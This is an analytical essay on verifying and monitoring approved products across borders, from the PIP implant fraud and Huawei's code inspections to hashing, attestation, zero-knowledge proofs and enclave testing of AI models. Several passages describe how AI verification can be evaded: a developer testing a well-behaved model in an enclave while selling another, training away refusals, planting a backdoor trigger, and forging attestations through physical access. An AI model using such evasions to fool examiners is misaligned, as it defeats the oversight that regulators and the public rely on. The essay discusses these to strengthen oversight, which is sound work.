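A company can pass an audit while selling a different product from the one in its files. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a European certificate for its silicone breast implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had assessed the design and audited the quality system. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that was not in the approved design. Employees hid the material and the related records when auditors were due.

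TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. The auditors did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. Invoices could have exposed the fraud, since PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. A laboratory test of a single implant bought from a supplier could also have revealed the wrong gel.

French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in 65 countries had the implants, including some 47,000 in Britain. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

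FDA inspectors visited PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. Despite this warning, the European certificate remained valid for another decade. Countries that recognised it did not conduct a second examination, so one auditor's failure affected all of them.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the auditor had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since changed the rules, and for most devices above the lowest risk class, auditors must now make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples. For added protection, a receiving authority could buy a few devices on the open market each year and compare them with the approved description.

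### Why a sound approval may not carry over

An honest company and a competent regulator can still produce an approval that misleads doctors in another country. The simplest reason is that disease is more common in some places than in others. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who do not (its specificity). If a share *p* of the patients have the disease, the chance that a positive result is right is

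0.9p / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)]

Among 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20 per cent have the disease, the software flags 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 69 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 people in a screening programme where 2 per cent have it, the software flags 18 sick people and 98 healthy ones, so a positive result is right about 16 per cent of the time. The software's measured accuracy is the same in both settings, but in the screening programme about five out of six people with a positive result face further tests they do not need.

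A study from southern India shows the effect with a much better program. Google developed its software for diabetic eye disease in the United States, and the Aravind Eye Hospital network uses it at 45 sites. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had American eye specialists regrade the photographs of a random sample of about 1 per cent of the patients screened between 2019 and 2023. For severe disease, the program's sensitivity was 97.0 per cent and its specificity 96.4 per cent. But only 3.7 per cent of the patients with usable photographs had severe disease, so about half of the positive results were wrong.

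That is still an excellent result for screening, because the program missed very few serious cases and a doctor examines the patients it flags. It is weaker evidence that the program would work equally well elsewhere, since some of Google's training images came from Aravind. The same technology had more trouble in Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it at 11 clinics. The program rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because many clinics had no darkened room for photography. It then referred those patients to a specialist, who could be hours away.

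Sensitivity and specificity can also change. Most such programs produce a score, and the hospital treats everything above a threshold as positive. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial program on past scans from almost 56,000 screening visits in one British region. With the threshold that came with the product, it would have recalled 48 per cent of the women for more tests, whereas human readers had recalled 5 per cent. Adjusting the threshold to local scans lowered the program's recall rate to 13 per cent. A software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled that rate, although the AI itself had not changed.

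### Testing the device locally

A local test can find these problems before patients suffer from them. The cheapest kind uses stored scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known, as in the British study. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90 per cent to within five percentage points, the number of sick patients needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

A hospital with a good archive can find 138 past cases fairly easily. To find that many among new patients, it would need to screen about 690 people at 20 per cent prevalence, or 6,900 at 2 per cent. A test on stored scans also needs scans from healthy patients to measure specificity. It cannot show how doctors will react to the program's advice.

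The largest randomised trial of breast-screening software took place in Sweden and tested Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. ScreenPoint had trained it on scans from several countries, and it already had a CE mark, so Swedish hospitals could have bought it without a trial. Researchers instead randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual practice. In the second, the program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

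Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include some that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12 per cent. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial showed that AI was not much worse on this measure but did not show that it was better.

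This trial is far stronger evidence than a certificate, because it measured what happened to patients when Swedish radiologists used the program. But it took almost five years from the first scan to the final result, and ScreenPoint had released newer versions by then. Few regulators could ask for a trial this large for every AI device. A reasonable compromise is to require a test on local scans for every product, and a randomised trial only for programs that will replace a doctor's reading or screen a large part of the population.

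Even the Swedish result may not hold everywhere. Sweden invites women from the age of 40 and screens them every 18 to 24 months, while Britain starts at around 50 and screens every three years, so a missed cancer has more time to grow. In February 2025 the British government announced its own trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.

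## Proving that the inspected version is the one in use

A hospital that buys Transpara can use the Swedish trial as evidence only if it knows it is getting the version that was tested. The same applies to any test or inspection. If a regulator is 95 per cent confident that the version it examined is acceptable, but only 80 per cent confident that customers have that version, the examination by itself supports only 76 per cent confidence (0.95 × 0.80) that customers are using an acceptable version.

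PIP exploited this gap by filling its implants with a different gel from the one listed in its files. Software is easier to swap than silicone gel, and swapping it leaves no physical evidence.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of Britain's telecoms equipment, and Britain spent a decade trying to confirm that the versions it inspected were the ones in use. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff, who numbered about 40 by 2019, held high-level British security clearances and worked independently of head office. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior official of the intelligence agency GCHQ, supervised the centre and reported on it every year.

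The staff could read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, but telephone networks run binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler makes from that text. To check that the two matched, the centre planned to compile the source code and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped to British operators. It called a match "binary equivalence", which allowed differences between the two files if the centre could explain them.

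The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's head office had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board called binary equivalence "a very challenging requirement" but thought the early work promising. According to the government's summary of the Board's 2017 report, the Board was still satisfied that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated".

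The Board was less confident in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, where it said it could offer only "limited assurance". Huawei had by then redelivered all the code, and every new package contained more than the old one. The centre and Huawei's engineers had worked on four products and could rebuild only one reliably.

By the time of the *Annual Report 2019*, no British operator had been able to install the one version that the centre could rebuild, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. After eight years of reading Huawei's code, it therefore still could not show that this code produced the software in British networks.

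The *Annual Report 2020* was the first with substantial good news, because the centre had matched eight product builds. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led the technical work, doubted it would last. In the *Annual Report 2021*, the Board said Huawei had again supplied eight matching builds and had promised matching builds, from December 2020, for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain.

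### Why the match took so long

A compiler should produce the same binary every time it receives the same source code and settings. Some of Huawei's compilers did not, and others changed how they optimised a program according to settings on the computer where they ran. The virtual machines Huawei used to build its software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some components with the same version number differed significantly. When the centre's binary differed from Huawei's, the staff could not easily tell whether the cause was the state of the build machine or code that Huawei had not shown them.

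Huawei also maintained many versions of the same product. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of its 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse different code for each operator. Huawei said the versions all came from one global product line, but the Board had no evidence of this and could not use inspections done in other countries.

The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. But the poor engineering had made the software almost as hard to verify as if it had been deliberately built to deceive inspectors. A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by requiring reproducible builds for approval from the start, when the manufacturer can still organise its work around them.

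The eight matches also did not mean the products were good. The Board had warned in 2019 that linking source code to a binary does not assure the software's quality or security, and in 2021 it reported no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. But knowing what was in the networks let the NCSC tell Huawei which faults to repair.

Political decisions then superseded the work. In 2022 the government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*). The Board's annual report has not appeared since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the Board's work has ended.

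Huawei's build process may have improved since. In April 2025, auditors from the security company atsec visited Shenzhen and marked the process as compliant with requirements for automated builds and build management, according to the *NESAS audit summary* (2025) from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. The audit is useful evidence about the process, but an operator still has to compare binaries to learn what its own base stations are running.

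### Version numbers and hashes

Vehicle rules use a simpler method. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in 2021, a manufacturer can give the software relevant to each approval an identification number, known as an RXSWIN. An inspector plugs a reader into the car's diagnostic port and compares the number with the approval records. If an update changes something the authority approved, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or apply for a new one, and must also change the number.

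The manufacturer assigns this number. Checking it will reveal that a car missed an update, but not that a manufacturer changed the software and kept the old number. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to protect the number against tampering and to keep data they can use to check that each version is intact.

A cryptographic hash can be used to check whether the software in use is the version that was inspected, and the manufacturer does not choose its value. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The chance that a given altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to construct an altered file that does.

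Publishing a hash of the weights (the trained parameters) almost solves the problem for an open-weight model. An examiner can publish the hash of the weights it tested, and a hospital that runs its own copy can compute that copy's hash in minutes and compare the two. The hash is much less useful for a model that customers reach over the internet, because the developer can publish the right hash and run a different file, and customers see only the replies.

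Even when a provider does run the right file, the hash of the weights leaves out a good deal that affects the model's behaviour.

| What the provider changes | Does the hash of the weights change? | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation | No | Different answers and refusals |
| Filters on requests and replies | No | Dangerous requests get through, or harmless ones do not |
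| Tools, such as web search | No | New abilities and new ways to attack the model |
| Compression of the weights | Yes | Usually a small loss of accuracy |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training | Yes | Anything from a new tone to the loss of all refusals |

Prompts alone can shift a test result. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to set out its answers, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A difference like this could make Z.ai's own API behave differently from the weights CAISI tested.

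Compression and fine-tuning both change a model's hash, so an inspector learns that something is different but not whether it matters. The hash will not match whether a provider has compressed the model to save money or trained away its refusals. An examiner should therefore test and record each compressed version that people are likely to use, and hash the whole configuration, including the prompt and the filters.

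Outsiders can also check a service by its behaviour. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta released. Eleven gave detectably different replies. A regulator could do the same for a closed model by keeping the replies from its evaluation and asking the same questions again later. This is inexpensive and doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it would miss a substitute that differs only on questions the regulator didn't ask.

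### Attestation by secure hardware

To prove what a distant server is running, the developer can have the server's own chips vouch for it. In outline, attestation works like this:

1. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes each layer of software before running it. The last layer hashes the model's weights, system prompt and filters.
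3. The regulator sends a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the hashes with those from the evaluation.

The signed statement can also include a public encryption key whose matching private key exists only inside the attested software. A user who encrypts a question with the public key knows that no other program on the server can read it and reply.

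Attestation adds little computing time. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for typical language-model queries. Apple has used attestation since 2024 to let iPhones check the servers that handle their AI requests, and Google launched a similar service in November 2025. Both companies built these systems to protect users' privacy, but the same signatures could show a regulator which model is running if the hashes covered the weights.

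The regulator has to trust the chipmaker, the software that takes the hashes and anyone who can physically reach the server. Physical access is a serious weakness. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published the *TEE.fail* attack. They placed less than $1,000 of equipment between a server's processor and its memory, which let them extract signing keys from current Intel processors and forge attestations. They showed that the forgeries also undermined the protection of AI programs on NVIDIA chips.

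Chipmakers generally say that their designs do not defend against physical attacks of this kind. A company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider may accept that weakness, but it should worry a regulator when the foreign developer owns the data centre, because the developer under examination then has the best opportunity to forge the evidence. Using a neutral data centre, or tamper-evident seals and surprise visits, would make such an attack harder. The two governments may also disagree about which chip to use, because each may distrust chips designed in the other's country.

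### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything more about the model's weights or requiring anyone to trust the developer's hardware.

1. The developer publishes a commitment *C* to the weights θ. Like a hash, it fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The regulator tests the model, and the developer proves that each test answer came from the weights behind *C*.
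3. Later, a user sends a question *x*. The developer returns the answer *y* and a proof that it knows weights θ which match *C* and for which f(x; θ) = y.
4. The user's computer checks the proof, which usually takes seconds or less.

Such a short check can cover billions of calculations because of a fact about polynomials. The proof software rewrites the model's calculation so that it is correct only if certain polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the checker compares them at one point chosen at random from *p* possibilities, a false claim therefore survives with probability at most d/p. With *d* at a billion and *p* at about 10⁷⁶, that is 1 in 10⁶⁷. (The actual systems add further steps, mainly to keep the weights secret and the proof short.)

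The user has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. The difficulty is the time the developer needs to produce the proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) with a version of Meta's Llama 3. At that rate, a 300-token reply would take 12.5 hours to prove, and the leading models are far larger.

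Spot checks would reduce the computing time. The developer could commit to every answer when giving it, and prove only those a regulator later picks at random. If 1 per cent of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to crash-free miles. At 12.5 hours per proof, proving all 300 would still take 3,750 hours on the same equipment.

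These systems also work with whole numbers, whereas AI models normally use rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model, which changes it slightly. The regulator would have to test the converted version or check that the conversion makes no important difference.

### Proofs about training

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs of answers identify a finished model but say nothing about how it came to be. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check claims about training itself:

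1. During training, the chips regularly record a hash of the model's current weights.
2. The developer keeps a transcript, consisting of the training data in order, the code, the random numbers and copies of the weights at intervals.
3. Inspectors take the recorded hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer for the parts of the transcript that explain them.
4. They rerun some of those parts and check that the training leads from one saved copy of the weights to the next.
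5. Governments keep track of who owns large numbers of advanced chips, so that a developer cannot train a second model on chips nobody knows about.

A verified transcript also shows roughly how much computing power went into the model. For most language models, the number of operations is about

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Several treaty proposals would set limits in these units.

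Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed the check on training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. It relies on a model doing slightly better on text it has just been trained on. If the transcript lists a batch of text before a saved copy of the weights, that copy should show traces of having memorised the text. The inspector can look for these traces with much less computation than repeating the training would take. The method worked in experiments with small language models such as GPT-2.

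Rerunning a sample of the training can easily miss a single falsehood. If the developer has falsified one of 1,000 segments, inspectors who rerun 20 have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. One segment is enough to plant a hidden trigger. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute planted one with 250 documents.

Repeating the training also raises the problem that the staff in Banbury could not solve. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips do not always add in the same order. Over millions of steps the differences grow, and an inspector cannot easily tell them from cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to repeat the training of GPT-2 exactly on different types of chip.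 *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) also makes calculations repeatable across chips. When two computers get different results from the same training run, its method traces the difference to one operation, which a referee can recompute.

With these methods, the inspector has to trust the chips' records and the register of chip owners, and the developer has to trust the inspector with its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would let the developer keep its data and weights private, but it takes even more computation than a proof of an answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and are trained for many thousands of steps.

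### Testing in a sealed environment

An outside test of a closed model normally puts one side at risk. The weights may leak if the developer hands them over, but if the examiner instead sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can keep them and train its next model on them. An enclave, a part of a server whose memory the hardware encrypts, can protect both sides because even the server's operator should not be able to read that memory.

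The developer and the examiner first agree on the program that will run the test. The enclave then attests that it is running exactly that program. The developer encrypts the weights and the examiner encrypts the questions so that only the enclave can read them. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only the results that both sides have approved. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report on the method, points out that an enclave supplies only basic guarantees, and engineers have to build the rest of the procedure on top of them.

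OpenMined, an American non-profit, makes software called PySyft for managing this procedure. In 2024 it ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used GPT-2, a small public model, instead of an Anthropic model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked revealing secrets.

The first tests with real secrets followed in 2026, when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute examined Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the Singaporean institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the examiners could not see the model's weights and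 that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies.

This is progress for examiners with private benchmarks, such as CAISI. In spring 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop methods for evaluations that must keep the data, the model or the benchmark confidential. NIST expects to use the results in voluntary standards, according to ExecutiveGov. The agreement does not oblige any developer to take part.

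The 2026 tests were easier than a test of a reluctant foreign developer would be. Flash-Lite was the lightest model in a family that Google had released the year before. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, so the examiners still had to trust Google not to tamper with the machines. If a foreign regulator did not trust a Chinese or American developer, the two sides could use a data centre in a third country.

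A sealed test also does not show that customers get the model that was tested. A developer could load a well-behaved version into the enclave and sell a different one, much as Volkswagen's cars ran one set of emission controls in the laboratory and another on the road. To prevent this, the enclave should include a hash of the model in its signed results, and the developer's commercial servers should attest to the same hash.

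### What cryptography cannot prove about a safety process

These methods can prove some facts about a developer's process. A developer can publish a hash of a test report on the day it writes the report and later show that the document existed before the model's release. An enclave can certify that a given model got a given score on a given test. A training transcript can show that the developer used the data it listed, within the limits of sampling.

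But a certified score does not show that the test was a good one. If the developer ran 50 tests and published the best five, all five certificates would be genuine. Regulators could reduce this selection by requiring developers to register tests before running them, or to run all of them in a system that logs every attempt. The developer could still try the model on another computer first.

Other claims in a safety case concern what people knew and how they decided. The developer may claim that engineers looked hard for hazards, that managers listened when somebody raised a concern, or that nobody found a reason to delay the release. A proof cannot check these claims because no calculation corresponds to them. A regulator has to judge them by interviewing staff, reading internal correspondence and protecting employees who report problems.

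## Monitoring and withdrawal after approval

Interviews and internal correspondence can show whether engineers looked hard for hazards, but not how often the finished product will hurt someone. Testing before sale cannot establish this rate either, because a test fleet might have to drive for decades to measure it. Authorities therefore approve products that appear safe enough, require companies to report what happens in use, and keep the power to restrict or withdraw the products.

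This arrangement works only if the authority can act before much harm is done. Suppose a software fault injures someone once in every 100,000 days that a car is in service, and the authority stops the fleet *D* days after the first injury. With *N* cars, the expected number of injuries is

1 + N × D / 100,000

The authority needs reports sooner when a fleet is larger. If it stops the cars after 30 days, a fleet of 1,000 would injure 1.3 people on average and a fleet of 40,000 would injure 13. If it took a year to stop the larger fleet, the average would be 147.

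### From incident to suspension

Monitoring works as a loop with five steps:

1. Event. The car crashes, breaks a traffic rule or fails to stop safely, and its computers record what happened. The UN rules of June 2026 make on-board data storage compulsory, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).
2. Report. The company decides how serious the event was and notifies the authority by the deadline for that category.
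3. Analysis. The company and the authority look for the cause. They also compare the car's record with the results that earned the approval, because a gap between the two can be an early sign of trouble.
4. Correction. The company repairs the software or stops using the car in the conditions that caused the problem.
5. Suspension. If the correction fails or takes too long, the authority restricts the product or withdraws its approval.

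The later steps are the least developed part of the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicitly linking incident findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. The Commission also proposed that companies have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such failures are a particular risk with driving software, because every car that runs the same version has the same faults.

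### What companies must report

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Collisions in which someone needs medical help, an airbag inflates or damage exceeds a threshold | Without delay |
| | | Driving outside the operational design domain, failure to reach a safe stop, and changes made to remove a newly found serious risk | Within a month |
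| | | All of these, plus misuse, tampering, cybersecurity problems, repairs and major failures that needed remote staff | Every year |
| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | Crashes with a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Within five days of learning of the crash |
| | | Other crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system | Every month |
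| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Manufacturer | Critical and other significant occurrences | In short-term and periodic reports |

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sends its urgent and one-month reports to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission. The yearly report, which must show that the system's performance is consistent with the pre-sale assessment, goes to the granting authority, which must share it with the others. Any of these authorities can ask for the underlying data, and the Commission says manufacturers should disclose whether they processed the data before handing it over. A receiving authority therefore has a right to evidence even if it examined nothing before the approval.

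The current version of the American order took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. Earlier versions required a first report of a serious crash within one day. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that the order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Handing control to the driver a second before impact therefore does not exempt a company from reporting.

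But the American order covers only crashes. It would not require a report if a robotaxi delayed an ambulance without hitting anything, even though the delay could endanger a patient's life. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US road safety agency, told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The EU's wider list would cover more such problems, though the company would still have to recognise them.

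The UN regulation also covers events other than crashes, but its categories need clearer definitions. Britain pointed out in October that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent. The Commission wants objective, measurable criteria, including thresholds for how abruptly a collision changes a vehicle's speed. Without them, two companies could put the same crash in different categories.

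RDW says Tesla must for now report on FSD Supervised every month instead of the normal once a year, and that RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the company. If a fault showed up only in these reports, and RDW spotted it in the first one, monthly reporting could cut the expected injuries in the 40,000-car example from 147 to 13. RDW also needs to know how often drivers correct the system, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the crash that would otherwise have revealed the fault.

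### Which updates need a new approval

Fixing a fault changes the approved product, so the authority has to decide which changes to examine. The EU's general vehicle approval law distinguishes three cases:

- A revision updates the documents when the vehicle still complies and needs no new tests.
- An extension is necessary when the change requires new tests or alters an entry on the certificate.
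- A new approval is necessary when the change is so large that the result is a different type of vehicle.

A driverless vehicle's certificate records its maximum speed, so a company that wants to raise its robotaxi's limit from 50 to 80 kilometres per hour needs an extension to the certificate. Changing the colours on the passenger screen would normally need no approval. Replacing the driving software with a single end-to-end model would probably create a new type, because the regulation defines a type partly by the system's design.

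Retraining is harder to classify because its effects are hard to predict. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working document that treats every retrained system as a new version would also require the manufacturer to release it under the UN's software-update rules. The United States has no equivalent rules, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*. An American company can usually update its cars first and answer to the federal regulator if something goes wrong.

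American medical regulators have a way to approve changes before a company makes them. Since 2022 federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA expects the plan to have three parts:

1. A list of the specific changes that the company intends to make.
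2. A protocol for making them, which covers how the company will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will control those risks.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, a program that helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. This was an early example of an authorisation that included a plan for future changes to the software.

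A plan for a program that detects eye disease might allow the company to retrain it for a new camera, as long as it still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed set of test images. Using it to detect a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The limit should be based on the version the regulator examined, not the previous release, so that small losses cannot add up as they can under 510(k).

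The company could also get a bad update through the test by luck if it tries enough versions. If each unacceptable version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing and the company tries 20, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A good plan would therefore require the company to record every attempt and use fresh test images for the final check.

The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would give carmakers similar freedom to update their models, but would rely on rules about the carmakers' own processes. A change control plan is easier for an outsider to check because it can set a minimum test result. Such a plan is harder to write for a car, because a car's safety depends on many more situations than a fixed set of images can represent.

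### California and Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets.

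California closed one setting to Waymo's cars after seeing them behave dangerously there. It did not have to show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo's good injury record would have been a weak defence because it covers only surface streets. The restriction was easy to enforce, since the cars, the depots and the company's permits were all in California, and officials could lift it once Waymo had corrected the problem. The restriction also protected people in other states, whose authorities had done nothing.

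A recall works more slowly but leaves a public record of the fault. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including one in software, to notify NHTSA and repair the vehicles. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases by late November, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. Cameras on the buses recorded the cars, so the district could tell without Waymo's data that the update had not fixed the problem.

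By 30 November 2026, Waymo had issued two more recalls on a single day, one of which had no remedy yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until engineers write a repair, only restrictions on the cars' use can reduce the risk, and a regulator that can impose restrictions itself doesn't have to wait for the company to do so.

### When the developer is abroad

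The company holds the most detailed record of an incident, and a regulator may have trouble getting all of it even from a domestic company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it video of the dragging either, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed the claim about the video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid fines of $2 million in total.

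American prosecutors could threaten people at Cruise with criminal charges. But if a developer's logs and engineers are in China, British officials can revoke its permit and still may never find out what the developer left out of a report. Companies also make innocent errors. NHTSA found that they had sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse, and it is still correcting the data.

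A regulator can check for under-reporting by comparing the company's list with one that the company does not control. Suppose police and hospitals record 30 injury crashes involving a foreign company's robotaxis, and the company reported 20 of them. This suggests that the company reports about two-thirds of its injury crashes, so if it reported 40 in total, the true total is probably about 60. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but serious crashes are more likely to appear on both, so the true total may be higher.

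Rare harms take time to appear, even when companies report honestly. The EU generally limits each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year, although in March 2026 the European Commission moved to lift this limit for self-parking cars. A company that added 1,500 robotaxis every January and ran each for ten hours a day would need almost three years to reach 30 million hours. That many hours without a death would support a claim that the vehicles meet the regulation's suggested fatality limit. Medical harm, such as a cancer that software misses at screening, can take as long to notice.

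Near misses can give earlier warning than crashes because they are more common. A Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested several indicators on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, distance to the vehicle in front, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. But these records may be of little use for assessing mistakes that only software makes, and a foreign regulator would still need the company's sensor data to calculate the indicator.

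### Models that nobody can recall

A carmaker can carry out a recall because registration records identify the owners, and it can often repair the software remotely. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because people can copy the parameters anonymously and run them on computers with no connection to the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working, and someone who uses it for hacking because its safeguards are weak has no reason to replace it.

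Openpilot, a driver-assistance program for ordinary cars, is a partial parallel. Anyone can download and modify its code, and the American company comma.ai sells a device that runs it. NHTSA opened an investigation after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The agency can question comma.ai and could seek a recall of its devices, but it would have much more trouble reaching every driver who runs a modified copy.

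For an open-weight model from abroad, the regulator has to work with the companies that distribute and use it:

- Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a faulty version and warn people who downloaded it through an account. This slows the spread of new copies but does not affect existing ones.
- Cloud companies that run the model for customers can watch for misuse, report incidents and switch the model off. A single decision can protect thousands of customers.
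- Deployers, such as a hospital or a bank that builds a service on the model, can keep logs, report harm and stop using it. They are usually within the regulator's legal reach even when the developer is not.

The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. If a hospital found that a model gave dangerous advice on drug doses, the regulator could publish the hash of that version and tell other hospitals to stop using it. The regulator would also have to ask them about retrained copies, which have different hashes but may have the same fault.

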